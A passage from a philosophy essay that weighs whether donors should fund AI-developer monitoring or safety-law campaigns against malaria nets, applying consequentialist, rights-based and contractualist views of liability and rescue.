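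Patients may have more to lose from a delay than customers or shareholders, because some will die waiting if a safety rule holds back a model that would have found a cure. Blocking a rescue, like enabling a harm, seems less bad than killing but worse than failing to help. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's cases, Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her, which would make the rescue impossible. It seems permissible for Valerie to use more force than she could to protect only herself. Amanda would be partly responsible for Billy's death, and a regulator who blocks a cure for no good reason would be partly responsible for the deaths of patients who needed it.

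These patients are innocent, so no liability discount applies to them. Monitors cause very little delay, so a campaign for monitors keeps more of its discount than a campaign for a long pause, although a pause might prevent more harm.

### When developers refuse to pay

Suppose the dam owner won't lower the water and no court will make him. The outsider could pay for the embankment, but she might object that this was his responsibility.

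The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks people owe others only as much help as they would have to give if everyone did their part. If a donor's share would be $2,000 a year, she still owes only $2,000 even when her neighbour gives nothing. Peter Singer disagrees. He thinks that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything comparably important, we should do it, even if other people could have helped and didn't. On his view, if two adults pass a pond where two children are drowning, and one adult walks away, the other should rescue both children.

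Anja Karnein reaches a similar conclusion by asking who should suffer for the unfairness. The adult who stays has a legitimate complaint against the one who left, but not against the second child. She should rescue both and, if she ruins her coat, ask the other adult to help pay for it.

David Miller argues that each person must do a fair share as a matter of justice, and others may force her to. She has humanitarian reasons to do more when people are in danger, but she doesn't treat them unjustly if she declines, and nobody may force her. Governments force people to pay, so on Miller's view it is much easier to justify making developers pay for precautions than making taxpayers cover what developers refuse to pay.

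These disagreements are mainly about how much a donor should give, so they matter less than they seem to when her budget is fixed. Suppose developers refuse to pay for independent monitoring. She has $2,000, and monitoring would save a life for every $2,500, while nets would save one for every $5,000. Singer would tell her to pay for the monitoring and then give more. Murphy limits how much she must give, but his principle requires her to do the most good within that limit, so it also favours monitoring. Miller would not say that she owes the money to the developers' potential victims, but she has a humanitarian reason to give it. If monitoring cost $20,000 a life instead, all three would have reason to prefer nets.

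Murphy's view may not apply to the developers' share. He writes about a duty to help that many people have in common, while a developer's first duty is to stop endangering others. If a man is holding a child under water, a passer-by who could pull him off can't excuse herself by saying that he ought to let go.

She could still choose to help someone else if she can't save everyone. She might think that a child with malaria has a stronger claim on her, because the villagers can demand help from the dam owner while the child has nobody to blame. But if the owner is never going to pay, the villagers' claim against him won't protect them from a flood.

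Refusing to prevent a harm when it was easy may increase what a developer owes later. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Jimmy, who is drowning in a river, and Sally, who could easily pull him out but doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Sally wouldn't originally have had to give up a finger to save him. Several philosophers think that once she has refused, she is liable to lose one if that is now the only way to save him. Adil Haque thinks she still owes no more than she did before. The same disagreement arises if the dam owner could have lowered the water for $1 million last month and the only remaining protection costs $3 million. On the stricter view he owes the full $3 million. On Haque's view he owes $1 million, leaving bystanders to pay the rest.

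### What each moral theory implies for premise 5

A **consequentialist**, who judges acts by their results, should reject premise 5 but may accept most of what it was supposed to show. The estimate for the hypothetical safety law didn't adjust for what companies would otherwise do with their money. If a dollar of their profits does 5 percent as much good as a donor's, as assumed for the dam owner, the law's cost falls from about $14,100 a life at full weight to about $2,200, whether or not the companies are guilty of anything.

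Adding a liability discount of 0.25 for the shareholders' 31 percent of the bill lowers the cost to about $2,050, a tiny change compared with the uncertainty about how much the law would reduce the risk. Like the budget route, this reasoning also helps campaigns for government aid. It doesn't apply to every customer, though. If higher prices force a clinic in Malawi to stop using an AI model, the clinic's dollar may be worth as much as the donor's.

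A rights theorist should accept premise 5 in a narrower form. Charging a liable developer up to the limit of its liability doesn't wrong it, and on Lazar's and McMahan's views those losses also count for less. Charging it more, or harming anyone else in a way that infringes their rights, needs a separate justification. Those who think a wrong is worse than an equally harmful misfortune may also let rescuers impose more harm on innocent people to save victims of arson than to save victims of lightning. If so, customers could have to bear more to prevent a disaster caused by a reckless developer than to prevent a natural one.

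But a rights theorist can accept all of this and still choose aid. McMahan imagines a state that can afford either a humanitarian war, which would save 10,000 people from wrongful killing, or a programme to eradicate a disease, which would save 100,000. The war may be necessary and proportionate. He thinks it is at least arguable that the state must fight the disease instead, though he admits this is controversial. The killers' liability makes the war permissible, but it doesn't make saving 10,000 people more important than saving 100,000.

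A **contractualist**, who compares claims person by person, should ask how much each person loses. Rethink Priorities borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which stopping a technician's painful electric shocks would mean interrupting the World Cup final broadcast for ten minutes. None of the millions watching has a complaint as strong as the technician's, so the broadcast should be interrupted.

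On this view, passing a charge on to customers can make it easier to justify. If a law costs $1 billion a year for ten years and 500 million customers share the cost, each pays $20 in total. If the law also reduces everybody's risk of death by one in 10,000, that protection is worth $1,000 to someone who values her life at $10 million, so no customer has much to complain about. The worker who loses her career and the patient whose medicine comes too late have far stronger complaints, even if their losses are a small part of the total. Scanlon also thinks people have less reason to object to a burden if they had a good chance to avoid it, so a developer that ignored its own alarms has less reason to object to liability.

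The contractualist may therefore approve of the law while advising a donor not to pay for the campaign. In the comparison with aid, a $63 million campaign had a 5 percent chance of passing such a law, so the campaign would reduce each person's risk of death by one in 200,000. The same money would buy about ten million nets, each of which would reduce a child's risk of death by about one in 900. The campaign would save more lives in expectation, 40,000 against about 11,500, but each child's claim to a net is more than 200 times as strong as anyone's claim to the campaign.

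Rethink Priorities, which would have Bill save a dying stranger before repairing Ann's window, gives a similar answer about slavery, a far graver injustice. It considers whether American philanthropists should lobby the government to pay descendants of enslaved people rather than help the global poor. It grants that the descendants' claims may be very strong, but isn't convinced that any one of them is stronger than that of a child who will die of malaria without help. It also doubts that special ties, such as shared nationality, give donors enough reason to help homeless people in their own rich country before much poorer people abroad.

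One objection is that reparations are a poor guide to AI risk, because they mostly repair past wrongs, while precautions prevent deaths. The developer's potential victim and the child with malaria may both lose their lives, so we can't discount the victim's claim on the grounds that the harm is smaller. Scanlon also allows people to object to how a principle treats their status, not only how it affects their well-being. A villager below the dam could complain that the owner is gambling with her life for money, which nobody can say about a river. This would make her claim somewhat stronger. But for injustice to decide the comparison between the campaign and the nets, it would have to make a claim more than 200 times stronger, which is hard to believe.

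The bigger objection is to judging claims by each person's risk in advance. Suppose a charity can spend $1 million on rescuing a climber who will otherwise certainly die, or on protecting the 500 villagers below the dam, who each have a 2 percent risk of death. The climber's claim is 50 times as strong as any villager's, so the charity should apparently rescue him. If it makes the same choice every year, an average of ten villagers will die for each climber it saves. Rethink Priorities allows some adding up, so that a rescuer could save 1,000 people with a 49 percent risk of death before one person with a 50 percent risk. But the villagers' risk is too far below the climber's for this to help them. Anyone who thinks the charity should protect the village needs a contractualism that gives more weight to the number of people at risk. Under such a theory, the campaign could take priority over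 the nets even if injustice adds nothing to anyone's claim.
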